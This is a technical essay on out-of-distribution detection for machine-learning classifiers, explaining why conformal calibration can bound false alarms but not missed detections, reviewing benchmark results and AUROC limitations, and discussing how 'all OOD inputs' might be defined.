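# Why out-of-distribution detection has no guarantee against missed detections, and what it would take to define "all out-of-distribution inputs" for a model

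## The two errors of a detector, and why training data bound only one of them

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs unlike its training data. Most models have no output reserved for such inputs. An image classifier with two classes, cat and dog, labels every picture "cat" or "dog", even a picture of an aeroplane. The classifier's confidence is not a reliable warning either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cat-dog classifier may label an aeroplane with high confidence if the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs. Engineers therefore add a separate detector, which should let cats and dogs through and hold back the aeroplane, so that a person can look at it or the system can decline to answer.

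Suppose the training photographs are independent draws from a probability distribution P over images. Nobody knows how to write P down, and the developers have only a sample from it. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from P and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. This definition does not clearly classify every image. The aeroplane is an easy case, but a cartoon of a cat or an infrared photograph of a real cat could count as either.

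Nearly all detectors compute a numerical score s(x) for each input x, higher for more unusual inputs, and flag x when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) mentions two simple scores: the negative of the classifier's highest class probability, and the distance from x to the nearest training example inside one of the network's layers. The inputs the detector does not flag form its accepted region, A = {x : s(x) ≤ τ}.

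A detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an ID input that it flags, such as a cat image sent to human review, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − P(A). A miss is an OOD input that it accepts, such as an aeroplane image that the model then labels as a dog. If OOD inputs come from some distribution Q, the miss rate under Q is Q(A). The developers have a sample from P, which they can use to estimate the false-alarm rate, but they may know nothing about Q.

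Papers differ in which of these errors they call a "false positive". *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of difficult photographs, reports FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. It counts ID as the positive class, so a false positive is a miss, and FPR@95 is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold lets 95% of ID images through. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same convention. Novello and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their FPR@TPR95 is a rate of false alarms. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise defines FPR95 as the rate at which ID samples are mistaken for OOD. The statistical papers that prove "control of the false positive rate" also mean false alarms, and a reader who comes to them from the benchmark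 tables could easily take the proof for one about misses.

### Bounding false alarms with in-distribution data

Bounding false alarms takes only ID data and some counting. The method is conformal calibration, and Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, work out its properties for this task. (In their notation low scores mark outliers; here the sign is the other way round.) The developers first train the score function and then leave it alone. Next they collect a calibration set of n further ID inputs that played no part in the training, and compute the score of each. When a new input x arrives, the detector computes

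p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1).

This is the conformal p-value of x. It is small when few calibration inputs look as unusual as x. The detector flags x when p ≤ a, where a is the false-alarm rate the developers will tolerate.

Suppose the calibration set has n = 999 photographs of cats and dogs, and a = 0.05. Then p ≤ 0.05 when the count plus one is at most 50, so the detector flags an input if at most 49 calibration scores equal or exceed its own. If 12 calibration scores equal or exceed the score of an aeroplane photograph, its p-value is 0.013 and the detector flags it. If 200 do, its p-value is 0.201 and the detector misses it.

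To prove this, suppose the new input is a photograph from P. There are then 1,000 scores from the same source, 999 old and one new, and nothing distinguishes the new one, so it is equally likely to have any rank. The detector flags it exactly when it ranks among the top 50, which happens with probability 50/1000, or 5%. Ties can only raise p, so they can only make false alarms rarer. The argument holds for any P, any number of pixels and any score function, and it is exact at n = 999, without a large-sample approximation.

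The bound assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. A new camera that shifts the colours of every photograph breaks it, and the 5% bound no longer holds even for cats and dogs. Calibrating on the training photographs also breaks it, because the score function was fitted to them and a new cat photograph tends to look more unusual than they do. The bound also does not apply to each kind of cat separately. A detector that flags every hairless cat and nothing else stays within the 5% bound as long as hairless cats make up no more than 5% of the photographs.

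The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. For any one set, the true false-alarm rate is fixed and may be somewhat above or below 5%, depending on which 999 photographs the developers collected. Bates and colleagues, citing earlier work on conformal prediction, report that for continuous scores this rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution across calibration sets, where ℓ is (n + 1)a rounded down. In the example this is Beta(50, 950), with mean 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.007. If many teams followed the recipe, about 95% would get a rate between 3.7% and 6.4%, and nearly half would get a rate above 5%. The relative spread shrinks roughly as 1/√(na), so low target rates need large calibration sets. Novello and colleagues checked the formula on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They split its extra images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 each,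 set a = 0.1, and found that the 53 rates scattered around 0.1 as the Beta distribution predicts.

A team can get a guarantee for its own calibration set by adjusting the p-values upwards. Bates and colleagues do this so that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the false-alarm rate stays within the chosen level, for all levels at once. In their example with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, a p-value of about 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The detector then flags an input only on stronger evidence, so it will also miss more OOD inputs.

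Something similar happens when the calibration data are dirty. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) examines calibration sets into which some outliers have slipped. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that they usually have high scores, which inflate the p-value of everything that arrives later. False alarms then fall below the nominal rate, and the detector loses power to catch true outliers. With a few aeroplanes among the 999 cats and dogs, the guarantee on false alarms would typically hold with room to spare while more aeroplanes got through. (If the stray outliers score lower than the ID inputs, false alarms can rise instead.)

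Systems that screen thousands of inputs need guarantees for whole batches, but the p-values of different inputs are dependent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this is because they are all computed from the same calibration scores. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence inflates the false alarm rate of Fisher's test, a classical way of pooling p-values into one verdict on a batch. At a nominal 5%, with a large batch three times the size of the calibration set, the test raises a false alarm about 20.5% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of ID inputs among those flagged, despite the dependence. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the proportion of false discoveries itself, not just its expected value, even when each outlier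 comes from a different, arbitrary distribution.

The bound counts only the ID inputs among the flagged ones. It does not count an OOD input that the detector accepts, such as an aeroplane, so even with that last condition it is not the universal guarantee a safety engineer would want.

### Why misses are different

The rank argument holds even if the score is useless. If s(x) is a random number that the detector generates afresh for each input without using the picture, the ranks are still uniform. The detector still flags 5% of cats and dogs, as guaranteed, but it also flags only 5% of aeroplanes and misses the other 95%.

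Suppose a detector flags every aeroplane as OOD, and P never produces aeroplanes. A second detector gives the same scores as the first except on aeroplanes, where it gives each one the score of a very ordinary cat. Both detectors have the same calibration scores, threshold and false-alarm rate, so no amount of ID data can distinguish them, even though the second misses every aeroplane.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, came close to building such a pair. They trained PixelCNN++, a generative model that assigns a probability to every image, on the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST and treated low-probability images as OOD. They then tested this detector on handwritten digits from MNIST. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random OOD input as more unusual than a random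 ID input, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector's AUROC was 0.097, far worse than guessing, because the model assigned higher probabilities to digits than to clothes. When they retrained the same architecture with an added penalty on the probability of digits, AUROC rose to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of held-out clothing pictures fell from −1550 to −1562. A developer with only clothing pictures would have found the two models nearly equal and, if anything, preferred the one that misses the digits.

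A toy calculation in the same paper shows how little the loss on ID data can change when a model assigns too much probability to OOD images. Suppose P is uniform over a million images, and a fitted model moves a little of that probability onto 100 images that P never produces, just enough to make each of them generally more probable than any image P does produce. The average negative log-likelihood on ID data rises from 13.8155 to 13.8156.

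So ID data cannot measure misses. It is still worth asking what a guarantee against them would amount to if one could be had from somewhere else. Let O be the set of OOD inputs that matter, under whatever definition one prefers, and consider the worst miss rate that any source of such inputs could produce:

the largest value of Q(A) over all distributions Q with Q(O) = 1.

If A contains even one point of O, such as a single picture of an aeroplane that the detector accepts, then one of the permitted distributions produces that picture every time, and the worst miss rate is 1. If A contains no point of O, every permitted Q gives A probability zero, and the worst miss rate is 0. Guaranteeing that at most 5% of OOD inputs will get through, whatever their source, is therefore equivalent to guaranteeing that none will.

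The bound on false alarms, P(A) ≥ 1 − a, concerns an average, which samples estimate well. A universal guarantee against misses requires every point of the accepted region A to lie outside O. Correctly flagging a million aeroplanes does not establish this, since accepting a single one would refute it. A detector that flagged everything would meet the requirement, because A would be empty. The difficulty is meeting both requirements together, since A must hold at least 95% of P and still contain no member of O.

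One may object that a distribution producing the same picture over and over is a mathematician's trick. It is less artificial than it sounds. A camera stuck facing an airline poster behaves that way, and so does an attacker who has found one picture that works. Still, the objection has something to it, because intermediate rates do become possible once concentrated sources are ruled out. Suppose that no set of inputs is more than M times as probable under Q as under some reference distribution R on O. Then Q(A) ≤ M · R(A), which can be any number between 0 and 1. But R is now an assumption about where OOD inputs come from, and nothing in the cat and dog photographs supplies it. (Theorems on the learnability of OOD detection make a more general move of this kind, by restricting which pairs of P and Q can occur.)

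Up to this point O could leave out everything that P can produce. Read literally, though, "not from P" allows Q to overlap with P, and then containment fails before anyone has built a detector. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set. Since A is one such set, a detector with a false-alarm rate of at most a has

Q(A) ≥ P(A) − TV(P, Q) ≥ 1 − a − TV(P, Q).

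With a = 0.05 and a distance of 0.1, the detector accepts at least 85% of the inputs from Q, whatever score it uses. For one particular distribution, it accepts every input. That distribution is P restricted to A, which here means the stream of cat and dog photographs without the ones the detector would flag. Its distance from P is exactly the false-alarm rate, so it differs from P whenever the detector has any false alarms. A stricter limit on false alarms only brings it closer to P, and the detector still misses it completely.

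This example is harmless, since every photograph in the filtered stream is an ordinary cat or dog and the classifier handles it as well as before. But it shows that the definition is too broad. If "OOD" means only "from a distribution other than P", it includes harmless inputs that no detector could or should flag, and a guarantee that covers them is impossible for reasons unrelated to safety.

Zhang and colleagues prove a related result that does not depend on the threshold. They treat detection as a hypothesis test on one input: a statistic φ(x), which may use perfect knowledge of P, decides whether to reject the hypothesis that x came from P. Their Proposition 1 applies to any statistic for which, with positive probability under P, knowing φ(x) does not determine x. For every such statistic there are distributions Q, different from P, against which the test's power (the share of OOD inputs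 it flags) equals its false-alarm rate. With false alarms at 5%, the test therefore misses 95% of inputs from Q, the same as the random score above. Each Q they construct gives φ(x) the same distribution as P does and differs from P only in how it distributes probability among inputs that share a value of φ. Because the test depends only on φ(x), it flags inputs from Q exactly as often as inputs from P at every threshold.

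Their example starts with the standard two-dimensional Gaussian P and the logarithm of its density, φ, which depends only on a point's distance from the origin. Suppose every point is moved onto one diagonal line while keeping its distance from the origin. The new distribution lies on a line that has probability zero under P, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum. A test on φ still cannot tell them apart, because the distances have not changed. A given detector can therefore fail even when the two distributions do not overlap in the sense of the TV inequality.

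The proposition fixes the test first and then chooses a Q that the test cannot detect. A different test may detect that Q, such as one that checks whether the two coordinates are equal in this example. The proposition shows that every detector covered by its condition gains power against some sources of OOD inputs by losing it against others, which is why Zhang and colleagues conclude that the relevant sources have to be specified. It does not produce a distribution that defeats every test, and it does not show that a detector for aeroplanes is impossible. The condition would not cover a statistic that gave each image its own unique number, but the filtered stream would still defeat that statistic, because such a stream exists for every detector that has any false alarms.

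Their Proposition 2 rules out perfect detection when Q puts probability on the support of P, which is the smallest closed set that has probability one under P. As worded, this is slightly too strong. The points on the diagonal all lie within the support of the Gaussian, yet the coordinate test separates the two distributions without error. The result requires that every set with probability one under P also have positive probability under Q. There are finitely many digital images, so for them the two conditions are equivalent and the proposition holds.

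Zhang and colleagues do not think that overlap explains the failures seen in practice. They find it reasonable, though untestable, to assume that a distribution of animals and vehicles would never yield a house number. If that assumption holds, a perfect model of P would give every house number a density of zero, and detection would be perfect. The misses would then come from errors in the fitted model, in regions that hold almost none of P's probability. These errors are hard to correct in practice because, as the toy calculation showed, ID data provide almost no information about those regions.

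Experiments on classifiers show the same trade-off between sources. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A common score, the Mahalanobis distance of an input's internal features from those of the training classes, reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had never needed features that tell a dog from a cat. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, they simulated a developer who knows the OOD data in advance by selecting the 32 feature directions that best detected one OOD dataset, ImageNet-OOD. Detection of that dataset improved, but detection of two others, Textures and iNaturalist, got worse, which shows that the useful directions depended on Q.

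### Two detectors from 2026

Recent detectors have the same asymmetry, and *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) states it openly for its own detector. That detector uses a continuous normalising flow, a generative model that turns Gaussian noise into images by a reversible map. Running the map backwards turns a 32 × 32 colour image into 3,072 numbers, which should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution if the image came from P and the model is perfect. For a single image, the detector measures how far the values depart from a standard normal distribution and how strongly they form regular patterns. It ranks each measurement against ID data and uses the higher rank as the score.

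For false alarms there is a theorem. The developers split n held-out ID images into two halves, one for the ranking and one for calibrating the combined score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-alarm rate is then at most

a + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n).

This bound is loose at realistic sample sizes. Bomatter and colleagues hold out 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles. With a and δ both set to 0.05, the bound for those images is about 0.196. The looseness comes from the method of proof, since the measured rates are close to the nominal ones and the rank argument, applied to the second half of the images, would give at most 0.05 on average.

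No such theorem bounds the rate of missed detections. Bomatter and colleagues state in an appendix that controlling misses is impossible without assumptions about how OOD data relate to ID data. They then analyse one assumed family, in which OOD images turn into independent Gaussian noise of the wrong variance. Real OOD images need not fit this assumption. In the paper's figures, images of house numbers turn into noise with a checkerboard pattern, which independent noise of any variance would lack. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, AUROC is 0.946 against the house numbers but 0.671 against CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, even though the model and the bound on false alarms are the same in both cases. Bomatter and colleagues also note that a poorer flow model should lead to more misses without changing the false-alarm rate.

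That protection comes from the held-out ID images, and a second detector shows what can happen without them. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) fits a probabilistic circuit to the ID data. The circuit is a network of sums and products that represents a probability distribution and allows many averages under it to be calculated exactly. The detector tests batches rather than single inputs. It records the likelihoods at selected nodes of the circuit, averages them over the batch and compares the result with the average the circuit implies. The threshold also comes from the circuit, through an approximate formula, so the method needs no calibration data.

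Bhumika K and colleagues ran the detector at a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.05 on batches of 1,000 handwritten digits. With the digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, the actual rate was 0.065 on batches sampled from the circuit and 0.178 on batches of real ID digits. At the full resolution of 28 × 28 pixels, the rate on real ID digits was 0.823. They explain that the circuit fits high-dimensional images less faithfully, and that its small systematic errors add up across nodes until they become detectable in a large batch. The test is correct that the real digits did not come from the circuit, but this does not establish whether they came from P. The near-perfect detection that the paper reports at full resolution also means less than it seems to, at least for batches of this size, because the detector flags about four out of five batches of real ID digits as well.

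The false-alarm rate depends a good deal on batch size. At 7 × 7 pixels, the rate on real digits was 0.078 for batches of ten and 0.081 for batches of a hundred, not far from nominal. Rank calibration on real data would also correct the rate for batches of 1,000, but each batch would then count as a single observation. With a = 0.05, the detector cannot flag anything until it has at least 19 calibration batches, or 19,000 ID images, and MNIST has only about 7,000 of each digit.

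## What tests on a few OOD datasets show

Researchers cannot measure misses on ID data, so they collect OOD data and count the misses there. They choose one dataset as ID, train a classifier on its training images, and run the detector on its test images and on several other datasets that share none of its classes. For each OOD dataset, they usually report the AUROC and the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID test images.

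### The current benchmark

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets out a benchmark suite that papers from 2026, such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), still treat as standard. Its largest ID dataset is ImageNet-1K, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. The near-OOD datasets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from other categories of the full ImageNet collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that its makers checked by hand. The far-OOD datasets are iNaturalist (plants), Textures, and OpenImage-O (varied web photographs).

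For the small CIFAR datasets, Zhang, Yang and colleagues classified OOD datasets as near or far by their content. ImageNet's classes were too diverse for that, so they labeled OOD datasets as near if existing detectors did poorly on them. Far OOD is therefore easier to detect on ImageNet by definition, at least for the detectors they tried. The labels also vary between papers. The 2025 survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* lists iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near.

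For FPR@95, *OpenOOD* (2022) treats ID as the positive class, while OpenOOD v1.5 treats OOD as the positive class. Read literally, the v1.5 definition requires a threshold that catches 95% of the OOD test images, which no developer could set before seeing those images.

The table gives Rozumnyi and colleagues' results for EVA02-L, which has 305 million parameters and was the most accurate of the eight classifiers they tested.

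| OOD dataset | Group in OpenOOD v1.5 | AUROC | Miss rate with 95% of ID accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | far | 0.998 | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 0.988 | 5.8% |
| Textures | far | 0.941 | 21.2% |
| NINCO | near | 0.967 | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | near | 0.927 | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | not included | 0.842 | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic, because each is the best result from 21 detectors, chosen separately for each dataset and metric after the results were in. A developer has to choose one detector beforehand, and Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, found no safe choice. They ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, which shared an architecture and ImageNet training data but differed in training method, and found that the best detector depended on the training method. A more accurate classifier did not reliably improve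 detection, since average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the standard network and then declined slightly.

The last row of the table uses images from ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier relabelling project had assigned some of these images to none of the 1,000 classes, and Rozumnyi and colleagues kept 655 whose content they could identify. One, labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small fish. Such images passed human checks when ImageNet was first assembled, so it is no surprise that they are hard to detect. Every combination of the eight classifiers and 21 detectors missed at least 64.4% of them.

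Results on other kinds of data can be worse. *MOOD* (2026) compares detectors for models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that had no OOD examples to learn from had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

Some of the misses in such tables are mistakes in the benchmark. Textures, for instance, includes pictures that show ImageNet objects, and a detector is correct to accept them. On a hand-cleaned sample of 288 Textures images, the miss rate for EVA02-L fell from 21.2% to 9.7%. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a more extreme case. A detector for scanned documents scored an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, far below chance, because memos were one of the classes in its training data. After memos were removed from the training data and the detector was retrained, it scored 0.911 on the same test.

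### What AUROC hides

AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, because it equals one minus the average miss rate across all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Most of that range is irrelevant in practice, since a detector that flags half of all cats and dogs is not useful. Suppose every aeroplane photograph scores higher than 94% of the cats and dogs and lower than the remaining 6%. The AUROC is 0.94, which looks good, but at a false-alarm rate of 5% the detector misses every aeroplane.

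Real detectors show milder versions of this. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the detectors KL-Matching and SCALE on Fi-ImageNet-1k with EVA02-L. KL-Matching had the higher AUROC, 0.801 against 0.639, but it also missed more images at the usual threshold, 75.4% against 68.2%.

A high AUROC can also conceal a small group of inputs that the detector always misses. If 99% of aeroplanes score above every cat and dog and 1% score below every one, the AUROC is 0.99, but catching the last 1% would require flagging every cat and dog too. If that 1% contains all the white aeroplanes against cloud, a detector used at an airport could miss every one of them despite its high AUROC. Even with an AUROC of 0.998 on iNaturalist, the detector accepts about 120 plants out of 10,000. The miss rate at a fixed threshold is a better measure for safety, but it is also an average over one dataset, and it ignores whether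 the model's output on an accepted input was wrong. *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) treats whether the output was wrong as the practical question.

### From one source to the next

Suppose a detector flags all 10,000 aeroplane photographs in a test as out-of-distribution. If the photographs are independent draws from a source on which the detector has miss rate q, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − q)^10,000. That probability drops below 5% once q exceeds about 0.0003, so the 95% upper confidence bound on q is about 3 in 10,000. For n images without a miss, the bound is roughly 3/n.

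This is a guarantee against misses only if the draws are independent. Ten thousand frames from one video of one aeroplane are closer to a single observation. The guarantee also covers only the source that supplied the photographs, however many images the developers add. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), for example, reports a detector with CIFAR-10 as ID data whose FPR95 is 0.00% on handwritten digits and 37.26% on CIFAR-100.

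Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the sampling error in miss rates with the spread between datasets. They drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of 14 OOD datasets and recomputed the miss rates. Across their eight classifiers, the typical sampling error was 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, while the spread between datasets was 12.7 to 16.4 points. Larger test sets reduce the sampling error but not the spread between datasets.

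Drawing any conclusion about a new source requires treating the datasets themselves as the sample. The rank argument behind conformal calibration then applies to datasets instead of photographs. If a fixed detector is tested on k kinds of OOD input and the next kind is exchangeable with those k, every ordering of the k + 1 miss rates is equally likely, so the new kind's miss rate is the highest with probability at most 1/(k + 1). OpenOOD v1.5 has six OOD datasets for CIFAR-10, so the bound is 1/7, or about 14%.

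Even if the assumption holds, this limit is weak. It takes 19 kinds to bring down to 5% the probability that the next kind gives a worse result than any so far, and 99 to bring it down to 1%. For EVA02-L on the five OpenOOD datasets above, the worst result is a miss rate of 33.1%, and the calculation doesn't limit how much higher the next miss rate could be.

But we have no justification for assuming exchangeability here. It was plausible for the calibration photographs because one process produced them all and the developers sampled from it at random. Nobody samples OOD datasets at random from a population of possible kinds. Researchers use what is public, discard what overlaps with the ID classes, and sometimes choose images because models fail on them. ImageNet-O, an older test set, consists of images that a standard classifier confidently mislabelled. The images in Fi-ImageNet-1k had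 already fooled human labellers, so it is unsurprising that all eight classifiers found it harder than all the earlier datasets.

The out-of-distribution inputs that reach a deployed system come from different sources, such as a cracked lens, a product that did not exist last year, or someone trying to fool the model. They may well be easier to detect than SSB-hard, but the benchmark gives no probability that they are.

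The value of k is unclear because it depends on what counts as one kind. OpenOOD counts Textures as one kind, but Li and colleagues found that scores based on the classifier's uncertainty did about as well as chance on the "striped" images in Textures. If each texture counts as its own kind, k and the worst miss rate both go up, even though the data are the same.

Exchangeability can also fail because researchers often use OOD data to build or tune the detector, which makes the datasets they used unlike the next one. Lee and Kang (2026) measured the effect in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, they fitted a linear rule to separate ID from OOD images by their internal features. When they tested the rule on new images from the OOD dataset they had fitted it to, its average AUROC was 0.945. When they fitted it only to the other OOD datasets, the average fell to 0.747,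 while a score that uses no OOD data reached 0.808. The rule had largely learned to recognise particular datasets. The usual check on held-out images could not reveal this because those images came from the same dataset.

Lighter tuning did no such harm. When Lee and Kang tuned a single constant on the dataset that OpenOOD v1.5 reserves for validation, the two tests gave practically the same results. So the ordinary practice of choosing one setting this way seems fine. For everything else, their stricter test is fairer, though it still holds out only datasets that somebody chose for the benchmark.

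### Li and colleagues on why classifiers miss new classes

Li and colleagues argue that such failures follow from how detectors work. Most detectors use the features or uncertainty of a classifier that learned only to tell ID classes apart. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, while uncertainty-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which ID label to give. Neither score is the probability that the input came from another distribution.

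The main experiment uses four ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16) and three OOD datasets (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist). Each pair of classifier and dataset gets an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images, which is an advantage no real detector has. On the harder datasets, the oracle still could not cleanly separate new ID images from new OOD ones. Even with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a much larger network trained on internet-scale data, the error on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5%.

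The oracle is linear, so a more flexible rule might separate features that the oracle cannot. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in calling its remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. The experiment is still persuasive evidence that the features carry limited information about new classes.

A second source of error is easier to reduce, but only when the OOD data is known. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated a given OOD dataset from ImageNet, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. In the earlier ImageNet-OOD example, directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others.

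Their small classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks is the clearest case of the first problem. It was about 95% accurate on its own classes, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, which is why the AUROC reported earlier was near chance. The same problem occurs with text. A language model that classified the relation between two sentences with 96% accuracy accepted over 90% of the examples from two other sentence-pair datasets, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID examples.

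A classifier can still miss OOD inputs when it has an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tested this with keyboards and porcupines as the ID classes and pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but it did not work for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

They say the trouble is that current methods don't estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution, and they recommend methods that do. They do not conclude that OOD detection is "fundamentally difficult", since in their view a dog is plainly distinguishable from a car or a truck.

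This is right about dogs and trucks, but it makes the general task sound easier than it is. By Bayes' rule, which they use, the probability they want depends on how likely the input is under both P and the OOD source, and someone has to specify that source. Even if each OOD dataset is easy to detect once it is known, there may still be no achievable detector for all of them.

Experiments by others suggest the same conclusion. Balachandran discusses the argument directly and calls his results complementary to it. In 19 settings free of the memo mistake, a linear classifier with access to OOD labels reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it.

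Rozumnyi and colleagues offer a partial counterexample to the claim about missing features. They tested vision-language models, which compare an image with written names, and added names of things outside ImageNet to the list. With their best automatically generated list, the lowest miss rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 51.2%. When the list held the correct names of the OOD objects, one model missed only 6.0%. The features were good enough in that case, and the detector had lacked the right names.

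Choosing names involved the same trade-off between sources as choosing feature directions. Averaged over eight models, names from a general dictionary gave a miss rate of 1.2% on iNaturalist plants and 74.6% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Names of close relatives of the ImageNet classes gave miss rates of 40.4% and 58.6%, respectively.

### Less similar inputs can be harder to detect

If detection only got easier as inputs became less similar to the training data, developers could test a few datasets of the most similar OOD inputs they could find and treat the result as a worst case for all less similar inputs. The terms "near" and "far" encourage this assumption.

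*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods in 3,795 hyperparameter settings on seven benchmarks. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit. Anthony and colleagues varied the colour or brightness of an unfamiliar object in the image and compared it with that of the region the classifier relies on, such as the lesion in a photograph of skin.

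Their most controlled experiment used chest X-rays and classifiers that detect an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright area. They pasted small squares, each covering 1% of the image, onto test X-rays as the OOD feature. With the Mahalanobis distance, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, and AUROC fell by an average of 6.3% from the brightest to the darkest. They then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers. This made dark squares easier to detect, and AUROC fell by 4.3% from the darkest to the brightest. Since the squares covered the same range of brightness both times, the reversal must come from what the classifiers had learned.

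The skin images contained real ink marks and colour charts that doctors had left in the picture. Red ink resembles a lesion more than black or green ink does, and most detectors found it more easily. The average AUROC gap between similar and dissimilar colours was 7.1 percentage points for feature-based methods and 1.5 for methods based on the classifier's confidence. To check that the images with red objects did not differ in some other way, Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts, and the gap persisted for most methods. The missed colours also affected the classifier, whose accuracy was 20 points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on images with black ink.

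The finding is limited to objects that are hard to detect in the first place. Anthony and colleagues left out charts covering 10% or more of the image because detectors found those easily in any colour. Two of the benchmarks, on photographs of pills and metal nuts, have only 18 and 16 OOD images. A diffusion-based method showed no drop on the skin images.

A measure of similarity to the training data other than resemblance to a lesion might restore the expected order. But that measure would have to be chosen before seeing the detection results. Otherwise "near" just means "hard to detect", as it does for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5. By that definition, handwritten digits would be near clothes for the generative model that assigned the digits higher likelihood, even though the two look nothing alike.

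Anthony and colleagues suggest that even a large change of colour adds little to the score in feature-based methods because it tends to move an image along feature directions in which the training data already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives such directions little weight. The researchers used the colour charts to identify five colour-sensitive directions. Removing these directions shrank the gap between colours on the ink images for several methods. Random colour changes during training, which require no OOD examples, helped some detectors and made others worse.

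## Ways to define "all OOD inputs"

A detector can be guaranteed to miss nothing only if its accepted region A contains no member of O, the set of OOD inputs that matter. To prove or even test this, the developers need a rule for what belongs to O, and the rule has to settle unclear cases such as cartoon cats as well as clear ones such as aeroplanes.

The usual formal statement of the task omits that rule. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for instance, the alternative to P is a distribution from a family of candidates, so what counts as OOD depends on which distributions are in the family. In the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the meaning of "distribution" depends on the application.

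Researchers disagree even about common cases. Li and colleagues describe the usual division between semantic shift, where an input belongs to a class absent from the training data (the aeroplane), and covariate shift, where the input looks different but keeps its label (the cartoon cat). Some researchers want detectors to reject both, because covariate shift usually makes models much less accurate. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that this contradicts the aim of building models that generalise beyond their training data. On that view, a detector should accept a cartoon cat if the model can recognise it.

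A definition of "all OOD inputs" can be exact even if nobody can tell which images satisfy it, and people can sometimes tell by means that a detector doesn't have, such as a location record or a biopsy. Anthony and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they decline to fix an absolute boundary, arguing that nobody can define one in advance without presupposing a perfect detector. We can ask three separate questions about a candidate definition: whether it classifies every input as OOD or not, whether anyone could decide membership without already having a perfect detector, and whether anyone could check that A contains no members.

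### Outside the support of P, or where its density is low

Taken literally, "out of distribution" defines O as everything outside the support of P. Once P is fixed, this definition classifies every image as ID or OOD, but nobody can apply it, because a sample is not enough to determine the support. Suppose one source produces only cats and dogs, while another also produces an aeroplane once in every 100,000 photographs. A thousand photographs from the second source will contain no aeroplane with probability 99%. Two developers, one using each source, could therefore have data that look alike even though an aeroplane is OOD for the first and ID for the second, and neither could tell from the data whether accepting an aeroplane was a miss.

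Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that even the slightest Gaussian noise gives every point in pixel space a positive density. If camera noise were Gaussian, the support would be the whole space. No image would be OOD under this definition, so a detector that accepts every image would have no missed detections.

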